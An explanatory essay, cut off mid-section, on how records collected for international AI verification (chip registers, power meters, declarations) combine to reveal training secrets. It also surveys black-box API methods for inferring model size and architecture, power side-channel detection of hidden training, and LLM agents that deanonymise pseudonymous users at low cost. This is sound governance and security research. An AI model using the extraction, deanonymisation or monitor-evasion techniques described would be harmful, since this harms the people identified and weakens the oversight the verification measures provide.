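# The mosaic effect in AI verification: judging and limiting what combined records reveal

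## The mosaic effect and the records AI verification would collect

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless alone reveal something sensitive once someone combines them. In an invented but realistic example, a customs file lists the delivery of 20,000 AI chips of a known model to a data centre, and the site's electricity meter shows a steady draw of about 28 megawatts for ninety days. The customs file gives the site's capacity, but not whether the chips are in use. The meter gives energy and dates, but not which generation of chip is running, and generations differ severalfold in the arithmetic they do per unit of electricity. Dividing the power draw by the number of chips gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about what a chip of that model draws at full load with its share of servers and cooling. So all the chips were running at full load for three months, and if they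 spent that time training a single AI model, the training took roughly 6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Many companies would treat that last figure as a trade secret.

The idea comes from US intelligence work, where analysts warned that an adversary could gather unclassified fragments and assemble classified information from them. It then entered secrecy law. Agencies that refused requests under the Freedom of Information Act argued that a document with nothing secret in it could still reveal a secret when combined with other information, and courts often deferred to them. Executive orders also came to let officials withhold information for this reason. In a well-known nuclear case, photographs from a 2008 presidential visit to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz showed control-room screens, and the security expert Ralph Langner matched the contents of those screens with the structure written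 into Stuxnet, the malware that attacked the plant.

### Why states would want verification, and why operators fear it

An agreement between rival states to limit AI is worth little if neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but still fail to do it. Their precedent is the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the realistic options for arms control and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. One rule they imagine would require developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass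 destruction before releasing it on a large scale. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, suggests narrower claims to check, such as that a given set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones.

A verification measure is any procedure that gives an outside party evidence about whether someone is following an AI rule. The operator is the company or state whose AI activity is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. A rival is anyone who could use the operator's secrets against it. Most of the difficulty in an agreement between the United States and China would come from each state being both verifier and rival.

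Such an agreement is no longer a purely academic idea. Talks on AI safety were among the main results of the Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the issues that could complicate those talks. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, described three complementary approaches to checking claims (through oversight, proofs and infrastructure) and cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

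The engineering is at an early stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in August, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo is building a pilot around a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to break the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. IFP, a Washington think tank that examined the July letter in a 2026 report, estimates that barely 50 people work in the field worldwide and calls that count optimistic.

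Operators have reasons to be wary of the collection of these records. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure, and they regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports the same reluctance throughout the AI industry and its suppliers. It says that states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and that most companies have economic or political reasons to withhold information. Baker and colleagues worry most about the theft of models, data and code. Even without stealing any of these, a rival can profit from learning how large a competitor's model is and how long it trained, because those facts show which approach is worth copying and roughly what copying it would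 cost.

IFP, writing about public disclosure, thinks such concerns are manageable. It says most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the industry-wide technical metrics, so publishing those would hardly shift the balance between them. For a particular company's activities, IFP argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, but it would still keep some details of recent breakthroughs private. In effect, it concedes that company-level records, which are what verification collects, are sensitive.

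### The records

Baker and colleagues sort the possible measures into six layers: security features inside AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include customs data, financial transactions and site inspections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts twenty mechanisms in hardware alone. Judging what a rival could learn requires knowing what record each kind of measure leaves.

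| Family of measures | Record it produces |
|---|---|
| On-chip features | Logs of what a chip ran, with counts of operations, memory accesses and traffic |
| Network taps | Copies or digital fingerprints of the data that chips exchange |
| Power and other analogue sensors | A physical signal, usually electrical load, over time |
| Chip and shipment records | The number, model, serial numbers and location of chips |
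| Declarations | The operator's own account of its training runs, compute use and staff |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Statements from employees about what the operator did |
| Evaluations | A model's scores on agreed tests |

Some of these records already exist. Ansari points out that cloud companies log chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for billing. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for arithmetic operations and for traffic between chips, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner who wanted to falsify them could do so. A register of chips would be fairly practical because one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

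Other measures need new equipment. A network tap intercepts the data passing between chips so that a device that both sides have vetted can compare it with the job the operator declared. Analogue sensors stay outside the chip and do not read the data, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter can detect training hidden inside declared inference (running a finished model for its users).

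Declarations are the easiest records to collect but the weakest evidence, and the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. They can still be detailed. IFP would like companies to disclose how their research headcount is changing and how they divide computing power among the first stage of training, later stages and commercial service. Interviews can expose a violation when employees' accounts don't match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes running evaluations in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip where only code that both sides approved can run and neither side can access the other's sensitive data. The score still leaves the environment and becomes another record.

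Nobody proposes relying on just one of these. Wasil and colleagues want to combine imperfect methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others, and Baker and colleagues want several layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, depends directly on joining records. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did. The verifier checks the register, perhaps by re-running part of the declared work, and then determines whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total that the declared work must add up to.

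The customs file and the meter from the opening example are natural inputs to that sum. The verifier relies on the mosaic effect to get its answer, and would miss a careful cheater if it could not combine records. But a rival can combine the same records to answer a different question.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A few quantities connect these records to the secrets behind them. The AI models at issue consist of parameters, which are numbers set by training, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. A model learns from tokens, which are fragments of text usually a little shorter than a word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Treaty designers favor it because it can be counted. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training compute exceeds 10^25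 FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about that level.

One can reach the number from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so utilisation in large runs is often between 30 and 50 per cent. In the opening example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second run for ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4, or roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

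One can also reach it from the model, by a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. It also fits the first stage of training, on a fixed body of text, better than later stages in which the model generates text and learns from the results.

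Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure obtained from the customs file and the meter. But training a model with one trillion active parameters on ten trillion tokens takes just as much. The two records together therefore reveal the product of parameters and tokens, but not either number. A rival that can also estimate the number of tokens, from a third record or from its own knowledge of the field, can calculate the model's size by division.

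The word "active" is needed because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. It contains many sub-networks, and a built-in router sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model might have five trillion parameters and use 500 billion per token. Its training compute would look the same as that of an ordinary model a tenth of its size, so a rival who wanted the total parameter count would need other evidence, such as how much memory the model fills.

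The remaining quantity is step time, the length of one training step. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens, exchange their results and update the parameters. They do this in unison, so the site's power draw tends to rise while they calculate and fall while they wait for one another, in a cycle that repeats every step. Step time depends on the number of active parameters, the number of tokens in a batch, the number of chips and the utilisation. Meter readings taken many times a second can show this cycle, but a monthly electricity bill cannot, so two records both called "power data" may differ enormously in how much they reveal.

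### Ranking measures by sensitivity

A sensitivity ranking orders measures by how much sensitive information each exposes when taken alone. A negotiator facing dozens of possible measures can use it to decide which to offer early and which to hold back until the other side makes concessions in return. It also lets a ministry or a company's security department argue about one measure without reopening the whole package, the full set of measures that apply to one operator.

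Few published works rank verification mechanisms by sensitivity. Ansari grades them by feasibility, from currently deployable to speculative, and Wasil and colleagues group them by whose cooperation they need. The closest to a sensitivity ranking is in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which covers ten ways of checking where exported AI chips are, who has them and what they are doing. It rates these checks by how much access they need to premises, systems or sensitive information. Only on-site inspection is rated "invasive". Four checks are "relatively invasive": video inspections (during setup only), video walkthroughs directed by an auditor, surprise requests to send back a chip, and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers. The five "not invasive" checks are tracing chips through export papers, confirming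 a chip's location from the delay in its replies to trusted servers, screening customers, auditing that screening, and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business.

This grouping seems about right as a guide to the burden of each check. It also suits Avellar and Grunewald's advice to run light checks continuously and save on-site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. But the "not invasive" checks reveal more when someone pools their records. Export papers give the number and model of the chips, delay measurements locate them, and the business check gives their declared purpose. Together these records supply two of the four terms in the hardware formula above, the number of chips and their peak speed. The missing terms are running time and utilisation. A power meter would supply the running time and narrow down the utilisation.

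This may not matter much for export control, since the seller knows how many chips it sold. But Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could later help monitor international agreements on AI, where the records might go to a rival state.

A ranking of single measures leaves out joint exposure, which is what a rival can learn about a secret from all the records together, beyond what it already knew. This background knowledge can come from public sources, the rival's own expertise or espionage, and it can make a record useful to the rival even if the record looks uninformative to an outsider. Joint exposure can be worse than a ranking suggests, as with the customs file and the meter, or milder, as when two records that both look alarming reveal the same fact.

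Anyone assessing a package of records therefore needs to know whether and how much sensitivity rankings mislead, and how to limit what the records reveal together while still giving the verifier enough information. No published study appears to have measured the mosaic effect in AI verification, so the answers have to come from experiments on single kinds of record, the mathematics of inference, experience in fields such as nuclear inspection and official statistics, and illustrative calculations with assumed inputs.

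## Listing the secrets and what rivals already know

An assessment has to start with a list of secrets, because nobody can judge how much a package exposes without specifying what it exposes and to whom. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* similarly says that fully specifying an attack on a database requires giving the attacker's goal and resources, including what the attacker knows from elsewhere. For an AI agreement, that means naming a secret, a rival and what the rival already knows.

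Rivals know different things, so the same meter reading is more useful to some than to others. A competing company knows what utilisation a good engineering team reaches, but it probably has no spies. An intelligence service may have satellites and stolen documents but still need its own country's AI companies to interpret them. Each entry on the list therefore has to be specific enough for an assessor to calculate an answer, and a statement such as "our training is sensitive" is too vague. One usable entry is the question of whether the Chinese government, with its own satellites and its companies' knowledge of training, could work out the parameter count of a certain American model to within 10 per cent before the model is a year old.

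### Eight secrets and their sizes

It helps to write down the size of each secret in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining possibilities in half.

Suppose a rival knows only that a model's parameter count is between 10 billion and 10 trillion, and wants to find it to within 10 per cent. It can list candidate sizes, each 10 per cent larger than the last, starting with 10 billion, 11 billion and 12.1 billion. The top of the range is 1,000 times the bottom, so the list covers it in ln(1,000) / ln(1.1), or about 73 steps. Picking one step out of 73 takes log₂(73) = 6.2 bits, so just over six well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one.

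The weights, which are the values of those parameters, are far larger. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits still leaves 4 trillion bits.

The sizes in the table below are illustrative calculations of the same kind. The durations are rough judgements, with one published estimate as a reference point. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the IFP report on the July letter, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail the leading models by around eight months.

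| Secret | Approximate size | Assumptions behind the size | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 4 to 16 trillion bits | One trillion parameters at 4 to 16 bits each | About 8 months as a commercial lead; longer if the model is dangerous in the wrong hands |
| Training code | 100 million bits | A million lines, compressed | 1 to 3 years, since much of it carries over to the next model |
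| Parameter count | 6 bits | Within 10%, from 10 billion to 10 trillion | About a year |
| Training compute | 7 bits | Within 10%, from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP | About a year |
| Data mixture | 100 bits | The shares of 20 sources, at 5 bits each | 1 to 2 years |
| Capability level | 1 to 70 bits | From a single pass or fail to ten test scores in whole percentages | Months, usually until release |
| Chip stock | 7 bits per chip model | Within 10%, from 1,000 to 10 million chips | Several years, though the number changes every quarter |
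| Research direction | 5 bits | One of 32 plausible approaches | 6 months to 2 years, or until someone publishes |

"Data mixture" here means how much of each kind of data, such as code or Chinese text, went into training. The text itself would run to hundreds of trillions of bits.

Size is a poor guide to value. Five bits that tell a rival which research approach worked could be worth more to it than the whole code base. But size does show how much a record must carry to give a secret away. A meter that sends one 16-bit reading a minute produces about 8.4 million bits a year. Leaking 16 trillion bits of weights at that rate would take nearly two million years, even if the meter sent nothing else, whereas the parameter count would fit in a single reading. (Whether the readings do in fact depend on the parameter count is another matter.)

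An assessor of the mosaic effect should therefore worry mostly about the short secrets in the table, which a few modest records can reveal. The models, data and code that Baker and colleagues most want to protect from theft are the large secrets. Power meter readings, customs files and staffing declarations can't contain them, but a network tap could capture them, so it needs protection against theft.

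### What outsiders can already see

Much of the chip stock is visible without any agreement. AI data centres are large and give off a lot of heat, and in many places their owners need local authorities' permission to build them. The research group Epoch AI maintains an open database of these sites. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find them through news reports, company announcements and social media, and then buy satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

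Permit applications give more detail. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Some applications include blueprints. Companies also volunteer information. In a 2024 report, the developer Crusoe disclosed the power capacity and the number of chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Company filings show capital spending, and job advertisements show which skills a company is short of, which is a clue to its research direction.

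Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site from a photograph. It first estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, using the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch then divides the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips. When the analysts don't know the chip model, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

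The database now covers 96 data centres with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that this was 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its analysts expect four in five of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures available for comparison, but the analysts had tuned the model on those same figures, so this is a weaker test than it looks. They also report that when they mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size.

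An error of up to 1.4 times in either direction leaves a range of about seven steps of 10 per cent, so just under 3 bits remain unknown. For a covered site whose chip model is known, anyone with an internet connection already has more than half of the 7 bits in the table. A rival with money can do better. States have their own satellites, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a commercial firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of data centre activity to companies.

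The coverage is uneven, however. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local permit databases are often online. A register of chips would therefore probably reveal more about Chinese operators than about American ones, even if both filled in the same form. Some sites are hard to assess from above, whatever country they are in. A standard Amazon building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI also often can't tell who is using a site, because rental deals between AI companies and cloud companies tend to be secret.

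Images and permits also show a site's capacity but not how it is used. Average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, but a rival can't learn from a satellite photograph of a cooling tower which weeks were busy or whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

### Estimates from a model's public interface

A company that sells access to a model lets anyone send it text, read the replies and time them. Outsiders have long used price and speed to guess the model's size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says these guesses are uncertain by a factor of two or more because they depend on assumptions about the hardware and how the company runs it.

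Li's alternative is to estimate a model's size by testing its recall of obscure facts. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can solve a logic puzzle, so it has to store that fact, and each parameter can store only a few bits. Li put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line relating accuracy to size. When Li left each model out in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 per cent interval is about a factor of three either way. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions for safety reasons.

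*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead. Nearly every model has trained on *Hamlet* and the Bible, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić gave models short fragments from 37 such works, asked for the next word, and calibrated the scores on 19 ordinary (dense) models. When each model was held out of the calibration, its predicted size was within a factor of two of the truth. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower limit. That limit held for all 16 tested, but ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the real size. Applied to closed models, the method implies at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Each profile takes a few million tokens of input, which is cheap.

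A third method can reveal a model's architecture. Just before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every possible token from a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. A rival who collects the scores from enough prompts in a table can use linear algebra to find how many independent numbers produced them, which is the hidden dimension. Most companies responded to early versions of this attack by hiding nearly all the scores. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume that companies still provide one score, for the token actually produced. They rebuilt the table from that score by sending each prompt up to a million times. They then timed the replies to long prompts to estimate the number of layers.

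On 32 open models, the attack's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23 per cent on average. For models above three billion parameters, its estimates of the total parameter count were off by about 53 per cent. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the attack works on a leading model. The median target needed about 400 billion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a state.

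Public interfaces and physical records provide evidence about different aspects of a model. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that factual knowledge tracks total parameters better than active ones, while training compute depends on active parameters. A rival with both kinds of evidence could therefore estimate the share of parameters active at once, a design choice that neither kind of evidence reveals alone.

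None of this works on a model that outsiders can't query. If a company uses a model only internally, a rival may start out lacking most of the 6 bits. These internal models are also probably the most important ones for an agreement on automated AI research to cover.

### Marginal exposure

Marginal exposure is what a record or a package of records adds to a rival's background knowledge. For a whole package, it is the same as joint exposure. An assessor who ignores that background knowledge counts secrets the rival already knew as exposed by the package.

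Li's interval for the parameter count runs from a third of the estimate to three times it. This ninefold range contains about 23 steps of 10 per cent, and choosing among 23 steps takes 4.5 bits. So a package that fixed the count to within 10 per cent would add about 4.5 bits for a model with a public interface, and up to 6.2 for one without. This calculation treats every size in the interval as equally likely and ignores the one case in ten that falls outside it, but it is close enough for planning.

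The same reasoning applies to the customs file and the electricity meter from the opening example. If Epoch AI already lists the site and the chip model, the customs file mostly adds precision to a number that rivals could look up. The meter shows when the chips ran and how hard, which the photographs don't. An operator with limited bargaining power would do better to disclose the customs file and negotiate over the meter readings.

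A California law requires AI developers to publish a summary of the datasets they train on. xAI sued to stop it in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with those of its competitors, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

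That puts the burden on the operator to say what a disclosure would add, which seems right. But uniqueness is a slightly different test. A company's data mixture could be ordinary and still be unknown to its rivals, and if it were published, they would learn at least that they needn't look for a better one. The matter also isn't settled. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

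### Whether rivals' knowledge makes a record safer

The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks that publishing general findings about AI would do little harm because leading companies probably know them already, which is in effect an argument about marginal exposure. These findings include how capability grows with resources, how much each stage of training contributes and how best to divide computing power among the stages. IFP also points out that publication used to be normal. For example, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed results on scaling in 2022. IFP would keep this disclosure voluntary.

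The argument is persuasive for the companies IFP has in mind, because telling a rival what it already knows gives it no advantage. But IFP doesn't measure what Chinese companies know, and a government or company further from the frontier might learn a good deal.

In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that a good statistical database should reveal nothing about any individual that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural version of this standard, mainly because of what the attacker may already know. In a well-known example, a woman's height is secret, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone then publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out her height exactly, even if she wasn't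 measured for the survey.

For an AI equivalent, suppose a rival knows from a leaked email that a company's next model will use twice the industry's usual amount of training text per parameter. An industry body then publishes the usual amount. That figure contains no company's secrets, but combined with the email it gives the rival the company's ratio. A record of the company's training compute would then let the rival work out both the model's size and the amount of training text.

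Both sides are right about different records. A record is harmless if rivals already know what it contains, but dangerous if they can combine it with what they know to learn something new. Well-informed rivals already know most general findings about AI, but they can often learn more than others would from records about a single company because they understand training well. IFP's premise therefore supports publishing general findings, but it also implies that a company's power readings or compute totals would be especially revealing to its most capable competitors. IFP separately argues that disclosing company-level activities serves the public interest, and that argument could hold even if the disclosures revealed a lot to rivals.

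The reply is also weak because Dwork and Naor show only that damaging background knowledge can always exist, not that any particular rival has it. Taken alone, their result counts equally against every useful record, including harmless ones. It becomes an objection to a specific package only when someone says what the rival is supposed to know and how the rival would have learned it.

### AI agents that link records

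Scattered facts used to be fairly safe because putting them together took a lot of work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI has changed this for people who post under pseudonyms. The researchers chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the AI's answers. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web.

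The agent identified 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers also ran it on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had released with identifying details partly removed, and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists.

A second experiment compared AI with older matching methods in a more controlled setting. The system extracted clues from each Hacker News account, searched a pool of LinkedIn profiles for similar ones, reasoned about the best candidates and gave a confidence score, which let the researchers set how cautious it should be. At 99 per cent precision, it found 45.1 per cent of the matches, while the best older method found 0.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step, since searching alone found 4.4 per cent.

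Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are biased, because people who link to their LinkedIn page don't care much about anonymity and their accounts are easier to identify than most. On a harder task, matching the same person's posts across different film forums on Reddit, the system found only 2.8 per cent of matches at the same precision. Lermen and colleagues also argue that the agents use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so they lower the cost of identifying people more than they add new capability. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which names the mosaic effect as the core of the threat, reports similar costs for a related task. Starting from little more than a name and an employer, its agent built a personal profile with over 90 per cent factual accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than three dollars.

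These experiments are about people, and nobody has published the same test on chip registers and meter readings. A large intelligence service could always afford analysts for its most important targets, so cheap linking changes less for it than for a company or a small state. The results apply most directly to records about staff. A declaration that lists researchers by specialism and start date, without names, closely resembles the profiles in these studies. An agent could probably match many of the entries to public career pages, and knowing who works on what gives a fair idea of research direction. An assessor should therefore treat anything a rival could find in public as background knowledge, even if there is no sign that the rival has looked.

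Operators' own AI agents may be adding to what rivals already know. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines agents that search the web while working from a company's private documents. Each query can look innocent, but someone who sees enough of them can reconstruct sensitive facts about the company. To counter this, the researchers train the agent with a penalty on the particular queries that make the leak worse, taking into account what earlier queries revealed.

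## What each kind of record reveals alone

Before combining records, an assessor needs to know what each one reveals about the listed secrets on its own. Researchers have tested power readings far more than any other kind of record, and they have tested evaluation scores to some extent. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on chip registers or staffing declarations for AI, so the best evidence on those two comes from the Second World War.

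### Power readings

A power record is a list of times and watts. A meter on a building can give several readings a second, and software that polls a chip's own sensors can give about ten. A probe clamped around the chip's supply cables can take ten million a second.

The level of a chip's power draw reveals little about a model's size. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual Nvidia chips every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and 405 runs of inference. Larger models, larger batches and longer texts all raised the power, but only until the chip neared its limit. Beyond that point, extra work lengthened the run but hardly changed the power. Companies try to keep expensive chips busy, so most chips in a frontier training run are probably near the limit. A chip drawing 700 watts could be helping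 to train a model with 100 billion parameters or one with a trillion.

Energy is more informative. In the fine-tuning runs, the energy used in one training step closely followed the number of arithmetic operations in that step. The relationship held even for model sizes that Wang and colleagues had left out when they fitted it. But the number of operations depends mainly on active parameters multiplied by the tokens in a batch, so the energy of a step leaves the same ambiguity as total training compute. (Over a whole run, total energy also caps the computing a site could have done, though only loosely.)

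If a site serves customers, its power record also reveals demand, which the list of eight secrets leaves out. In the inference runs, the timing of incoming requests affected the shape of the power trace more than any other factor. Wang and colleagues used the request log from recorded chatbot traffic to predict power second by second, and the median correlation between predicted and measured power was 0.83. They didn't try to infer requests from power, but a rival could at least see which hours were busy. An operator that wants to keep demand secret should add it to the list.

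#### Recognising training on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider can tell what a chip is doing without trusting any software the operator controls. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. They ran each of 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ten times in inference and ten times in each of three forms of training. The remaining traces came from 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

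A program reduced each trace to 30 features, most of them about how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. It first decided whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether that work was training. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen. The program recognised training mainly by the parameter update at the end of each step, when the chip is mostly waiting for memory and the current briefly becomes quieter.

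The program's success on unfamiliar models suggests that training looks similar whatever the model, so a verifier could get its answer without learning which model the operator was training. The answer is one of three options, so it carries at most 1.6 bits. But the trace behind it contains 50 million readings, and a rival that keeps the trace can search it for other information. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the program's performance, so the verifier doesn't need most of the readings.

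The experiment used a single chip, while a frontier run uses thousands. Every training trace also included at least one complete update, and nobody knows yet whether the same program would work on other hardware.

#### Recognising training from outside the building

A meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a building is easier to install and to protect from tampering than a probe on every chip. Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham tested this kind of metering on simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In half of their simulations, a data centre was running one large training job and several small ones. In the other half, inference replaced the large job.

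The program looked for a fluctuation that repeated roughly once a second, as training steps do. Steps speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the program allowed for changes in the cycle's length. It detected at least 96 per cent of the large training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the inference cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

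The main weakness is that all the power data came from a model of a data centre. The training part of the model draws on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference part themselves and did not check it against real traces. Measurements on one A100 chip don't resolve this, because the training cycle changed that chip's power by only about 0.4 per cent. Power should swing much more in a large cluster, where thousands of chips work in unison. The program also detects any regular cycle, whether or not training causes it, so some kinds of bulk inference or a chip's own power controller could trigger it.

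To find the cycle, the program has to estimate its length, which is the step time, so a facility meter good enough for the verifier also reveals the step time to a rival. The program sorts cycles into frequency bands 0.0625 Hz wide, so it can estimate the length of a one-second step to within about 6 per cent, and averaging over a longer period should improve on that. A meter that takes only the minimum two readings a second can't distinguish a cycle that repeats 1.2 times a second from one that repeats 0.8 times, so the rival would need a faster meter to tell whether the step lasts 0.83 or 1.25 seconds.

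Step time alone reveals none of the eight secrets, because a rival with only the meter knows none of the quantities that determine step time. It becomes much more useful to a rival that knows the number of chips. The meter also shows when training began and ended, but even a much slower meter would probably show this if the run dominated the site's power use.

#### Checking a declaration

A verifier could instead check only whether a chip is doing what the operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. A program learned from recordings of three declared activities (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from all three. On a test day, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared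 training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declaration. Ordinary non-AI computing, for example, kept the alarm on 99.8 per cent of the time. A rival that sees only the alarm log learns when the operator departed from its declaration but almost nothing about what it did instead, so the log is one of the least revealing records proposed.

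The verifier has to make the reference recordings on the operator's own chips, and they have to cover every declared activity. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle hours. With recordings from a single session, the program flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days. An operator that runs many models would therefore have to let the verifier record all of them in detail, including any unreleased ones, over several sessions. The verifier would end up with a labelled library of the operator's workloads, which the assessor should count as a record in its own right.

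All three studies also considered operators who try to disguise training, and detection held up against most of the attempts but not all.

### Known models and unknown ones

These studies were about what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) instead tried to recover a model's design from an Nvidia A40 chip's power and temperature. They read both about seven times a second, for two minutes at a time, using software that any cloud customer can run.

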